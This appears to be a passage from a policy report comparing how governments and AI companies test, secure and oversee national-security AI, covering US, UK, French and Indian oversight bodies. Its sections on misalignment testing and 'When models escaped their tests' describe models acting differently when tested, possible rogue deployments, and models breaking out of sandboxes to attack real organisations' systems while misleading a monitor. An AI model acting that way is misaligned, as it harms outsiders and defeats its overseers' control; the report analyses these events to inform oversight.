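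Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who led the previous revision, said before starting it that the directive's basic approach "remains sound". More recently, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tighter definitions rather than a complete rewrite.

Congress could also set rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons. If they became law, a president could not cancel them with a new memorandum.

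### Does an agency "collect" the data inside a model?

Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan signed in 1981, lets US intelligence agencies collect, keep and share information about Americans only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved. Those procedures generally treat information as "collected" once an agency receives it. The agency must then limit how long it keeps the information, who can see it and how staff search it.

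These rules are poorly suited to language models. A company may have trained its model on web pages that mention millions of Americans. If buying the model counted as collecting all that information, an agency could use almost no commercial models.

In November 2024, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued interim guidance on whether an agency that acquires an AI model also "collects" its training data. According to *The Collection Fallacy* (Feldman, 2026), the agency does not collect the data if it can't access it in its original form, either directly or by reverse-engineering the model. Acquiring most commercial models therefore doesn't count as collection, because the vendor doesn't hand over the data.

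The rules are much stricter when an agency fine-tunes a model on information about Americans that it has collected itself. The agency must then follow its procedures for using, keeping, searching and sharing that information. The guidance suggests that each question a user types into the model may count as a search of the training data.

Feldman argues that these rules make sense for a database but not for a model. Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model on a million intelligence reports, and one of them contains an intercepted email from a woman in Chicago. Under the Pentagon's procedures, the agency may have to delete her email after five years. Deleting the report won't remove the email's influence from the model's weights. To be sure that influence was gone, the agency would have to train the model again without the email.

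Sharing a model is difficult for a similar reason. An agency can send a colleague one report and hold back the rest, but it can't separate out what a model learned from one report. If the model is treated as containing all of its training data, everyone who uses it might need permission to see all million reports. That would also make it hard for agencies to follow NSPM-11's instruction to share their models.

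Feldman thinks cautious agency lawyers will conclude that training in-house is too risky. Agencies would then buy commercial models they can't properly inspect, and depend on the companies that make them. Or they would use retrieval from a separate library, where the old rules work better because staff can still delete a report or restrict who sees it. But he expects retrieval to be slower, and sometimes less capable, than a model trained for the job.

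As a remedy, he proposes a "safe harbour", meaning lighter rules for models that meet certain conditions. An agency would have to show that its model doesn't reveal Americans' personal information, after testers had tried to extract it and engineers had added filters. In the longer term, he wants the Attorney General's procedures to distinguish between storing a document and learning from it.

The strongest objection is that a model could leak memorised training data, such as the Chicago woman's email, years after the agency had deleted the original. Feldman replies that developers can reduce this risk, for example by adding random noise during training, though he accepts that no method is perfect. A safe harbour seems better than applying database rules to every prompt. But testers can only show that they failed to extract the information. Someone may later succeed with a better method,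 so an agency would have to keep testing for as long as it used the model.

He may also overstate how much the guidance prevents. Whether the strict rules apply depends on the training data, so an agency could still train a model on photographs of foreign airfields or on military manuals without most of these problems. One of his examples is Defense Llama, which the company Scale AI made by fine-tuning Meta's model on material such as military doctrine and the laws of war. It was already in use on classified government networks.

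The guidance may no longer apply. The intelligence director's office promised to review it every six months but has not publicly issued a revision, according to Feldman. Trump then rescinded NSM-25 and its "associated guidance" without listing the documents he meant. Executive Order 12333 and the Attorney General's procedures don't depend on NSM-25, so the underlying problem remains whether or not the guidance still applies.

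### One model, three builders

An AI model might read messages and travel records in many languages and suggest which people may be planning an attack. A company could sell such a model to the public or adapt it for an intelligence agency's classified network, or the agency could train the model itself.

| Question | Company model for the public | Company model for a classified network | Agency's own model |
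|---|---|---|---|
| Do California's and New York's safety laws apply? | Yes, if the model and company are large enough | Yes, on the same conditions, though secrecy may limit what the company publishes | No |
| Does NSPM-11 require it to be reliable and controllable? | Only if a national security agency adopts it | Yes | Yes |
| Must the agency prevent a vendor switch-off? | Only if a national security agency depends on it | Yes | Yes, but no vendor runs the model |
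| Do NSPM-12's security rules apply? | Not to ordinary customers | Yes | Yes, on the same network |
| Do the rules on Americans' data cover the training? | No | Usually not, unless the training used the agency's data | Yes, if the agency used its own data on Americans |

If a bank buys the public version to look for threats against its staff, the company selling it has its ordinary legal duties. The company can also volunteer the model for government testing under Trump's order of 2 June if the model's cyber capabilities are strong enough. If a civilian agency used the same product on an ordinary network to protect federal buildings, M-25-21 would apply. The model would probably count as high-impact because a mistake could deprive someone of their freedom.

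The classified version has to meet two sets of rules. The company may still have to publish a safety framework, and the agency has to test the model and make sure the company can't disable it. Buying the model doesn't usually count as collecting its training data. But once analysts connect it to intercepted messages, the normal rules for those messages apply. If the company fine-tunes the model on those messages, the stricter rules for training probably apply too, even though a contractor did the work.

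The government's duties still apply to the agency's own model, but the company's do not. Under Biden's framework, both classified versions would have counted as high-impact, so each would have needed a risk assessment and, where practicable, an independent evaluation. Whether they need these now depends on the new governance policy. None of the three would need the Pentagon's special review for autonomous weapons unless someone built it into a weapon that could choose and attack targets by itself.

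The agency would therefore face stricter rules than the company about personal data, but looser ones about dangerous capabilities. If it trained the model on intercepted messages, its lawyers would have to account for every American whose messages it used. Neither NSPM-11 nor the state laws would specifically require it to check whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

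## How does safety testing of state systems compare with commercial practice?

Companies that make frontier models mostly test what anyone could do with a model and whether it behaves as the company intended. Militaries mostly test whether a system can do a particular job in the conditions where troops will use it. A system could pass one kind of test and fail the other. Companies also publish far more about their results, although they often control what outside evaluators can see and publish.

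The table compares leading AI companies with American defence and intelligence bodies.

| Practice | Leading AI companies | US defence and intelligence bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Common before a major release | No specific public requirement |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour, such as deception | Common, but they have missed serious problems | NSPM-11 requires AI to be steerable and controllable, but sets no minimum scores |
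| Outside evaluators | Some, mostly by voluntary agreement | Mostly other offices inside the government |
| Published results | System cards and, from some companies, risk reports | Little about individual AI systems |
| Incident reports | Some voluntary disclosure; California requires reports of the most serious incidents | Reports of serious security incidents, within government |
| Security of weights | The company's own measures, which outsiders can rarely check | Classified networks, guarded sites and cleared staff |
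| Reliability in the field | Mostly benchmarks, and monitoring of customers' use | Realistic trials, especially for weapons |
| Authority to stop | The company, for models it runs itself | Commanders and agency heads |

### What do military trials test?

If the US Army wants software that finds tanks in drone video, it can decide in advance how many tanks the software has to find, from what height and in what weather. In what the military calls operational testing, ordinary soldiers can then use the software while testers hide some of the tanks under camouflage nets and jam the drone's signal.

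The Pentagon's test office judges weapons on their effectiveness, suitability, survivability and lethality. If the army connected software that recognizes tanks to a gun, the office would assess whether the combination destroys tanks, whether soldiers can keep it working, and whether it survives an enemy attack. AI companies rely more on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks, and a good score on a benchmark of tank pictures would not establish any of these things.

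Trials can also reveal problems with how people use a system, which a test of the software alone would miss. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* describes a Pentagon research programme that developed AI for air combat. Expert test pilots could override the AI, and often did so too early because they distrusted its unfamiliar tactics.

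But an operational trial needs a defined mission, which a general-purpose chatbot lacks. The 1.7 million people who have used GenAI.mil might ask it to summarise a regulation, write code or compare two suppliers. Testers can't stage a realistic trial of every possible use.

The Federation of American Scientists' memo found that the Pentagon lacked standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, especially for open-ended systems. In February 2024 the Pentagon and Scale AI began a pilot project to develop tests for military models. Scale AI also made a military model of its own, Defense Llama. The memo recommends that the Pentagon take over the lead from vendors, and that it test models before awarding a contract and again after deployment. NSPM-11 ordered standard test methods by October 2026, which could fill some of the gap in benchmarks.

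Most software has to pass a separate check before it goes on a military network. A senior official grants an "authorisation to operate", which means accepting the security risks that remain. The official checks who can log in, how the system protects its data and whether it has known weaknesses that a hacker could use, so a chatbot that gives bad advice could still pass.

### What do military trials leave out?

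An operational trial checks whether a system has the abilities the military asked for, while a company's dangerous-capability tests look for abilities that nobody requested. If the army adopts a general-purpose model to summarise maintenance reports, a trial might show that the summaries are accurate and useful to mechanics, but it wouldn't show whether the model could guide someone through making a biological weapon.

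The government has some reason to worry less about this, because its users have clearances and the public can't reach a model on a classified network. But some people with clearances have stolen secrets, and a thief who copied the weights would get all of the model's abilities, including those the army never used.

For some agencies, a dangerous capability is the purpose of the project. A company that finds its model is good at breaking into computers may add filters or limit the release, while a military cyber unit might take the same result as proof that the model is ready.

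Companies also test for misalignment, in which a model pursues something its developers didn't intend, or pursues the right goal in a way they would not accept. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) devotes much of its space to misalignment, including whether Claude could have abilities it hides, whether it might behave badly only in some situations, and whether the company's monitoring would catch such behaviour. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

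Operational trials are especially vulnerable to AI systems that behave differently when they seem to be in a test. Suppose an AI agent that manages military supplies has learned to follow the rules in apparent tests and cut corners otherwise. It would do well in the trial, and repeating the trial would only make its testers more confident. To find the problem, they would need to compare its behaviour in situations that look more and less like tests, or examine its internal workings.

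This omission matters little for software that finds tanks, because an image recogniser can make terrible mistakes but does not form plans that it could conceal. It becomes important as militaries adopt general-purpose models and let them act through other software.

Published evaluations of state-built models are hard to find. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, lists 15 evaluation reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, all on models from companies. These models include DeepSeek's, which METR tested without the company's involvement. METR mainly studies companies, so its list doesn't rule out evaluations of state-built models by others.

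The Chinese researchers who built ChatBIT published scores for it, but none for dangerous capabilities or deception. The Energy Department has promised a technical report with Genesis-Science-1, and that report could become a much better example of published testing.

Outsiders can learn something about the copies of commercial models that governments use from evaluations of the commercial versions. METR published its evaluation of o3 in April 2025, a month before Los Alamos received the weights. The results should still be informative if Los Alamos runs the model unchanged, but someone needs to repeat the tests if it has fine-tuned the model.

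### How well do outsiders check the companies?

METR's work in 2026 shows that an outside evaluator can find faults in a company's safety case. It also shows how much the evaluator depends on the company's cooperation.

In May, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample and question framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

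METR judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate but agreed with the company's conclusion because of other evidence, including METR's own tests. A company can be right that its model is safe and still have a poor method for finding out, and that method might fail with the next model.

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR found that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without people's knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

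The companies could not veto that report, but they could remove private information about themselves. Any company could also have left the project silently before approving the release of its information, and the public might never have known it took part. METR admitted that it sometimes left out unflattering claims when they were neither well supported nor very relevant. It also said its need for good relationships with the companies affected how it designed the project.

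Later reviews had different limits. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on the internal version of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

METR had much more access for two reviews it published in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions,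 but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative because it might help competitors.

Commercial secrecy can also stop the public from checking a conclusion, but in the commercial case the public knows that the assessment took place, who did it, what they concluded and roughly what the company removed.

Companies also miss faults in their own safeguards. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, software that screens for misuse. The company also raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Readers learned about the mistake because Anthropic publishes these reports.

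### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's closest equivalent to METR is the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which has overseen the testing of major weapons for more than four decades. The armed services run most of the trials, and the office gives a second opinion independent of the people who want to buy the weapon.

On 27 May 2025 Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons (Military Times, 2025). He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year.

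The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. The table shows the number of authorised civilian posts reported in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), with totals added.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
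| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Military Times (2026) put the office's starting size at 126 civilian posts, higher than GAO's figure. By GAO's count, the office lost two-thirds of its posts within weeks and had recovered to about half its old size by January. Cyber testing had nearly returned to its earlier staffing level, but land warfare had only five of its 19 posts.

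The number of weapons programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, after staying between 237 and 266 for four years. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as finishing their tests or being cancelled. But the remaining staff told GAO that they each had more programmes, sometimes in fields they didn't know well. They also had less secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

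The office depends on the Institute for Defense Analyses, a Pentagon-funded think tank, to provide technical help and store test data. CBS News reported in *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank* that the institute received a notice ending all its work for the office. According to GAO, the stoppage disrupted access to test data for about two months.

Hegseth defended his wider changes to weapons buying by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The Pentagon would accept more failed projects so that troops got useful weapons sooner. That can be a good trade in a war, when an imperfect drone may be much better than none. But the Pentagon needs good tests to know whether the trade is working, because a weapon that arrives early and fails in combat increases both kinds of risk.

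Congress has struggled to find out how the Pentagon weighed this. Congress told the test office to report on the effects of the cuts within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the office had not reported by May. In August, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) released a letter to Hegseth complaining that the Pentagon still hadn't provided any analysis to justify the cuts.

GAO warned that weapons could now reach troops with undocumented faults, but it didn't identify a weapon where this had happened. It also didn't report how many of the 173 programmes use AI, so the cuts are evidence about the Pentagon's testing in general rather than its testing of AI.

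Two details suggest that AI testing could suffer. The reorganisation closed the unit responsible for emerging technologies, and the office oversees few of the projects that use the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in 2024 to oversee more of these projects, but by February 2026 its list included only 15 of about 110. Staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid some tests. Military AI teams that want to keep up with commercial models have a strong reason to choose a fast route.

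Even at full strength, the office would leave out much of the AI in government, because it oversees weapons. It wouldn't normally assess a chatbot for administrative work or an intelligence agency's model for reading intercepted messages.

### What have auditors found?

GAO also examined 13 AI purchases at the Pentagon and three civilian agencies, and recommended that all four require officials to collect and share the lessons from each purchase. The agencies agreed. Without such a requirement, an army team could discover that a supplier's model fails in bad weather, and a navy team could later buy the same model without knowing about the problem.

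In another audit, GAO made 13 recommendations on how the Pentagon tests weapons. It wanted testers to help plan a purchase from the start, and users to give feedback throughout development. It also wanted weapons tested repeatedly as they change, instead of in one large trial near the end. The Pentagon fully accepted seven recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. Repeated testing would suit AI particularly well because developers can change a model's behaviour every few months.

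GAO is in some ways in a stronger position than METR. It works for Congress, so it doesn't need the Pentagon to invite it back. The Pentagon commented on a draft of GAO's report on the test office, but GAO decided which comments to accept. However, these audits mainly concern staffing, purchasing and policy. GAO didn't question a military chatbot thousands of times to see whether it would deceive its users, which is closer to what METR does.

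Trump's NSPM-11 may widen this difference. Nguyen and Horowitz describe how it brings testing inside the national security agencies instead of leaving it to NIST. Nguyen expects the agencies to build independent evaluation teams and a dedicated test range. Those teams could be very capable and, unlike most outsiders, could test a model on secret material. But they would report to the agencies that want to use the model, and the cuts to the Pentagon's test office show how quickly a department can weaken its own checks.

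### Who protects the weights, and who can stop the system?

Governments can probably protect model weights better than companies can. Los Alamos, for example, keeps o3 on isolated computers at a guarded site. Companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent theft, and Anthropic's August report covers the security of its weights. But a company has to serve millions of customers over the internet, so it can't isolate its models this way.

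Because classified networks are isolated, a developer may not find out if its model starts to behave strangely on one, and safety researchers elsewhere can't compare the behaviour with what they have seen. Agency staff have to notice the problem themselves.

Companies and agencies can both switch off the systems they run, but they may be reluctant to, because a company that withdraws a model loses revenue and a commander who switches off a targeting system during combat may lose the battle. Britain's JSP 936 directs staff to withdraw a system that exceeds set limits, whereas NSPM-11 doesn't specify what kind of failure should lead an agency to stop using one.

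### When models escaped their tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later published a brief independent investigation of the models' behaviour.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that a search of 141,006 of the company's own test runs had found that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems. The company later found a fourth incident that this search had missed. It then widened the search to about 481 million records of its models' activity and found no others as serious.

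All four incidents happened during exercises in which Claude had to break into a fictional target's computer. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a setup error had left a connection open, and the models attacked real systems.

Anthropic first described this as mainly an operational failure, because the models seemed to believe that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. After more analysis, it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them continue. When researchers replayed parts of the most serious case with clearer evidence that the systems were real, the model usually continued until the evidence was unambiguous.

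Anthropic's pre-release safety checks had not detected misalignment this severe, and it has since built a test that recreates part of the situation. In this test, Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. The newer models always stated first, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so they might behave differently in the real world.

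One AI monitor also failed when Anthropic tried it on the records. It missed the most serious incident because it accepted Claude's written reasoning that the targets weren't real. Other safeguards would have blocked the attack, but Anthropic had left them off to measure what Claude could do.

CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reported that Meta and Google had confirmed similar incidents.

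The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that evaluates companies' models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that in this case the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

A test that measured only whether the models completed their mission might have missed the problem, because all of them were trying to do the job they had been given. Evaluators might even have seen their persistence as a strength.

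Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and points out that its public products have extra safeguards. Both points are less reassuring for national security work, because Anthropic let the Pentagon use Claude Gov for offensive cyber operations, with monitoring that could not block anything. A military cyber unit might supervise the model more closely than in these tests, but it would also give the model the kind of task that led to the incidents.

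### Would a secret programme have disclosed the same thing?

The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions. If Anthropic had kept quiet, they might never have found out. The company says it began looking because of OpenAI's announcement, and it doesn't mention a legal duty to do so. California's law requires reports of serious safety incidents, but it mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it may not have applied to these events.

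Suppose an American intelligence agency trains its own model to find weaknesses in foreign networks. During a test, the model reaches the internet and copies data from a hospital's computers. The agency realises what has happened, but the hospital doesn't.

None of the main American AI rules would clearly require the agency to tell the hospital or the public. The state laws don't cover federal agencies, and NSPM-11 contains no instructions about AI malfunctions. NSPM-12 requires reports of serious incidents, but it is designed for attacks on the government's computers, and this attack came from a government computer. Other laws might require the agency to inform someone inside the government, but that would not necessarily help the hospital repair its systems.

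The agency would also have reasons to stay silent, since an announcement could reveal that the model exists or show a foreign government which weakness it used. Those are good reasons to withhold details and perhaps to delay a public statement, but much weaker reasons to leave a hospital unaware that someone has its patients' data. The agency could warn the hospital without explaining how the intrusion happened.

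The UK AI Security Institute's disclosure shows that a state body can be open about such an event. But the institute was testing a commercial model that the public already knew about, and publishing research on AI risks is part of its job. An agency with a classified model has neither reason to disclose one, so the difference here comes mostly from secrecy rather than from being part of the government.

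A useful reporting duty would apply whenever a government's AI system harms or enters an outsider's systems, even by accident. The agency would have to warn the victim and report the event by a fixed deadline to someone with a security clearance who doesn't run the programme. It would also have to look for such events. Anthropic found its incidents only by reviewing old test records, and it missed one on the first review.

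## Who outside the government can check a secret AI system?

The United States, Britain and France have legislators, judges and commissioners who could receive a report that a secret AI system had gone wrong, though few of them could examine the system themselves. India has fewer such people, and China's military answers only to the Communist Party.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, thinks AI will make these people's work harder. *The Double Black Box* (Deeks, 2025) describes one closed box inside another. The outer box is the secrecy of national security work, and the inner one is an AI model whose reasoning even its developers can't fully explain.

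A few outsiders can already see classified information. Suppose an analyst recommends putting a man on a watchlist. An investigator with a security clearance can ask the analyst why and compare the answer with the file. If an AI model made the recommendation, the analyst may not know the reason, and the file may contain only a score.

In a book review, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, Patel (2025) explains that government lawyers struggle to trace the data behind a model, especially if a contractor trained it. The review adds that legislators may never learn that AI contributed to a civilian death or a mistaken intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. They may also have little wish to investigate, because both major American parties see AI as essential to competing with China.

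Deeks wants Congress to pass a law that limits high-risk national security AI and bans AI from nuclear command and control. Agencies would report some uses of AI to Congress, much as they report covert operations. She also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI, a board of experts with access to secrets, and much fuller public explanations of why agencies use AI and how they keep it lawful.

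Patel supports more reporting but doubts that the approach used for covert action fits AI. A covert operation is a distinct event, whereas an AI system that sorts intelligence may run continuously and make thousands of small judgements. Congress would have to decide which judgements to hear about, and its members might not understand what they received.

The model's opacity, the inner box in Deeks's metaphor, may be less of an obstacle than the metaphor suggests. A tester can give a model 10,000 old cases and count its mistakes without knowing how it reached any answer. But the tester first needs access to the model and the cases, which secrecy prevents. An effective overseer therefore needs access to the system, the skill to test it, and the power to stop it.

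| Channel | United States | Britain | France | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Intelligence and armed services committees | Intelligence and Security Committee; Defence Committee | Parliamentary intelligence delegation; defence committees | Defence committee; none for intelligence | A legislature the party controls |
| Courts | Secret surveillance court; ordinary courts | Investigatory Powers Tribunal; ordinary courts | Conseil d'État; Constitutional Council | Supreme Court and high courts | Courts under party leadership |
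| Auditors | GAO; inspectors general | National Audit Office | Cour des comptes | Comptroller and Auditor General | The military's own auditors |
| Surveillance commissioner | Privacy board with one of its five members | Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Surveillance commission (CNCTR) | None | None |
| Information law | Exempts classified records | Excludes intelligence agencies | Exempts defence secrets | Largely excludes listed security bodies | Exempts state secrets |

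### What can legislators see?

The US congressional intelligence committees have strong formal rights. The law requires the president to keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, and they help set the agencies' budgets. Congress could refuse to fund a model, but that normally takes a majority in both houses and the president's signature. The committees also have small staffs, who can question officials about a test more easily than they can run one.

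The armed services committees write the annual defence authorisation bill, which already contains a little of what Deeks wants. The act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell the committees within 30 days if it changes its directive on autonomous weapons. The act for 2025 requires annual reports, until the end of 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys. Those reports could leave out software that only recommends targets to an officer.

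Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee has nine members from both houses of Parliament. They can see secret material, but ministers can withhold some of it and the prime minister can remove passages from the committee's reports. The committee mostly examines operations that have finished. It can embarrass an agency that uses a bad model, but it can't order the agency to stop. The Commons Defence Committee covers the armed forces and has less access to secrets.

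France's parliamentary intelligence delegation has four deputies and four senators, who met monthly in 2025 and questioned the heads of all the specialised intelligence services, according to Theatrum Belli's *La transformation du renseignement français face aux ruptures du monde*. The delegation can't examine ongoing operations.

No committee of India's parliament has a legal mandate to oversee the intelligence agencies. The defence committee can question defence officials and criticise spending, but the government can reject its recommendations.

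### When can a judge intervene?

Courts can order a government to stop using an AI system, which most oversight committees can't do. But someone usually has to bring a case, and a person flagged by a secret model may never find out. In 2013 the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a surveillance programme by lawyers, journalists and campaigners because they couldn't show that it would affect them.

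Even someone who knows about the harm may be unable to prove it in court, because the state secrets privilege lets the US government keep evidence out of a lawsuit if disclosure would endanger national security. A family suing over a faulty AI targeting model could face this obstacle. The Supreme Court set out the modern rule in 1953, after the widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The government said the plane had been testing secret equipment. When the report became public decades later, it described maintenance failures and revealed no details of the equipment.

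The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court avoids part of this problem because its judges see classified material without waiting for a victim to sue. One of its tasks has been to approve the rules for Section 702, a law that let agencies collect foreigners' communications without a warrant for each person. The programme also picks up messages from Americans who write to those foreigners. In March 2026 a judge found serious problems with the filtering tools agencies use to search this material, according to Baratta (2026), in *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion*.

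Those tools may not have been AI, but the ruling shows that a judge can find faults in secret software. Lawmakers told reporters that the court still authorised the programme for another year. Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June, but the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that surveillance can continue until the March authorisation expires. After that, agencies will generally need a court order for each target unless Congress revives the law.

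The public hasn't been able to read the judge's criticisms. The government had to publish the opinion by 13 September and missed the deadline. In *Why is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, Laperruque (2026) accuses the government of breaking the law to conceal misconduct. The privacy group EPIC sued for the opinion in November.

The court also reviews only surveillance that needs its approval. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* describes how US agencies buy Americans' location and browsing records from data brokers without going to a judge. An agency could use a language model to search those records, together with social media posts, for people likely to join a protest. Because the agency wouldn't need a court order to buy the data, no judge would have a routine reason to examine the model.

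Britain's Investigatory Powers Tribunal hears complaints about surveillance, in secret if necessary, and can cancel warrants or order agencies to destroy data. In 2023 it found that MI5, the domestic intelligence agency, had unlawfully kept people's data for years.

India's Supreme Court tried to supply the missing technical skill itself. In 2021, after journalists and others complained that the government had spied on them with Pegasus, an Israeli phone-hacking tool, the court said that national security did not give the state a "free pass". It appointed experts, who examined 29 phones and found malicious software on five, but couldn't establish that it was Pegasus. The experts couldn't test whatever the government had, and the court said in 2022 that the government had not cooperated with them.

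### How France checks its surveillance algorithms

France has the most relevant example of an outside body reviewing software before an intelligence service uses it. Its surveillance commission, the CNCTR, advises the prime minister on requests to use intrusive techniques, including what French law calls "the algorithm".

The algorithm looks for suspicious patterns in connection data, such as who contacted whom and when. For example, if a terrorist group told its members to call a new number and then stay offline for two days, the software could search for phones that did this. A separate office under the prime minister runs it, so the intelligence services can't browse the data. If a phone matches, the service gets an anonymous alert. It then needs authorisation to learn the owner's name, and separate authorisation to put that person under surveillance. The commission gives its opinion at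 each step.

Vincent Mazauric, the commission's president, told deputies in September 2025 that this is not mass surveillance, because an algorithm looks for a defined group and produces only anonymous signals (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 94*, 2025). But Jourda's *Avis présenté au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles* (2026) describes the software as processing data that passes through telecom companies' networks. To find the few phones that match, it may have to process the data of many people who have done nothing suspicious. Mazauric's defence is stronger for the people the services identify than for everyone whose data the software reads.

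By then the prime minister had authorised six algorithms, and five were running. Intelligence Online's *Techniques de renseignement* (2026) reported six in service the following June, when the government sent an evaluation to the chairs of the law and defence committees in both houses.

The commission has substantial power to stop a system. If the prime minister overrules its objection, the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, must rule within 24 hours. Mazauric said that no prime minister had ever overruled the commission, because the threat of court review was enough to make them follow its advice.

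Mazauric called a loss of technical competence the greatest risk the commission faces. Its fourteen case officers, who include judges, military officers and engineers, handle about 100,000 requests and carry out 120 to 130 inspections a year. He gave one encouraging example, a search tool that a service uses every day and now lets the commission use.

Intelligence services also keep some files closed to the commission, saying they contain information from informants or other sources outside its remit. Mazauric objected that those files could also contain data the commission is supposed to check. The commission does not oversee what the foreign intelligence service does abroad, and it has no role in checking a targeting model built by AMIAD, the defence ministry's AI agency.

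A court has already restricted the algorithm's use. In June 2025 the Constitutional Council struck down a rule that let the algorithm analyse full web addresses, which can reveal what a person reads or searches for. The council thought the law had too few limits. It also blocked an extension of the algorithm's use to organised crime.

The government responded with a bill to restore both powers with more safeguards. The commission would get 30 days instead of 72 hours to study a new algorithm, or 45 days if the algorithm used web addresses, and permanent access to the data that the algorithms process. The final provisions are in the military planning law, Assemblée nationale et Sénat's *Loi no 2026-791 du 16 août 2026* (2026). That law followed another Constitutional Council review, so its terms may differ from the version Jourda examined in May.

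These algorithms search for patterns that people have chosen in advance, so the commission can read the rule and judge whether it is too broad. If a service replaced the rule with a language model that flagged suspicious activity without preset patterns, the commission would also need to run tests. The longer deadline and more engineers would both help with that.

### Commissioners in Britain and the United States

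Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is a senior judge with a staff of inspectors and a panel of technical advisers. For the most intrusive surveillance, a minister signs a warrant and one of the commissioner's judges must approve it before it takes effect. The judges can stop an agency from collecting data for a model, but the model itself doesn't need their approval. They also have no general role in checking military targeting software.

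The MI5 case shows how much the commissioner relies on the agencies to be candid. MI5 reported its data-storage problems in 2019, years after some of its staff first noticed them, and inspectors had visited in the meantime.

The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board can examine classified counterterrorism programmes but can't order an agency to end them. The board has five seats and needs three members to conduct official business. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed two Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten. The chair was already due to leave, so only Beth Williams, a Republican, remained.

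In May 2025, a federal judge ruled that the dismissals of the US privacy board's Democratic members were unlawful (Bloomberg Government, *US Privacy Board Democratic Members’ Dismissal Overturned*, 2025). The D.C. Circuit (2025) then suspended his order while it considered the government's appeal. In November 2026, James was still urging judges to protect the board (*Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, 2026).

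The board has too few members to open or close projects, according to The Record, but its staff can continue work that the full board approved. Williams has defended this arrangement by pointing to a policy the full board adopted in October 2024, which lets staff publish reports as long as one member remains.

In April 2026 the staff published a report on Section 702 that praised the programme and warned that the FBI might be missing threats because it searched for Americans' information too rarely. The FBI made more than 57,000 such searches in 2023, 5,518 in 2024 and 7,413 in 2025. Civil liberties groups dismissed the report, and one critic called it a "BethCLOB report", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

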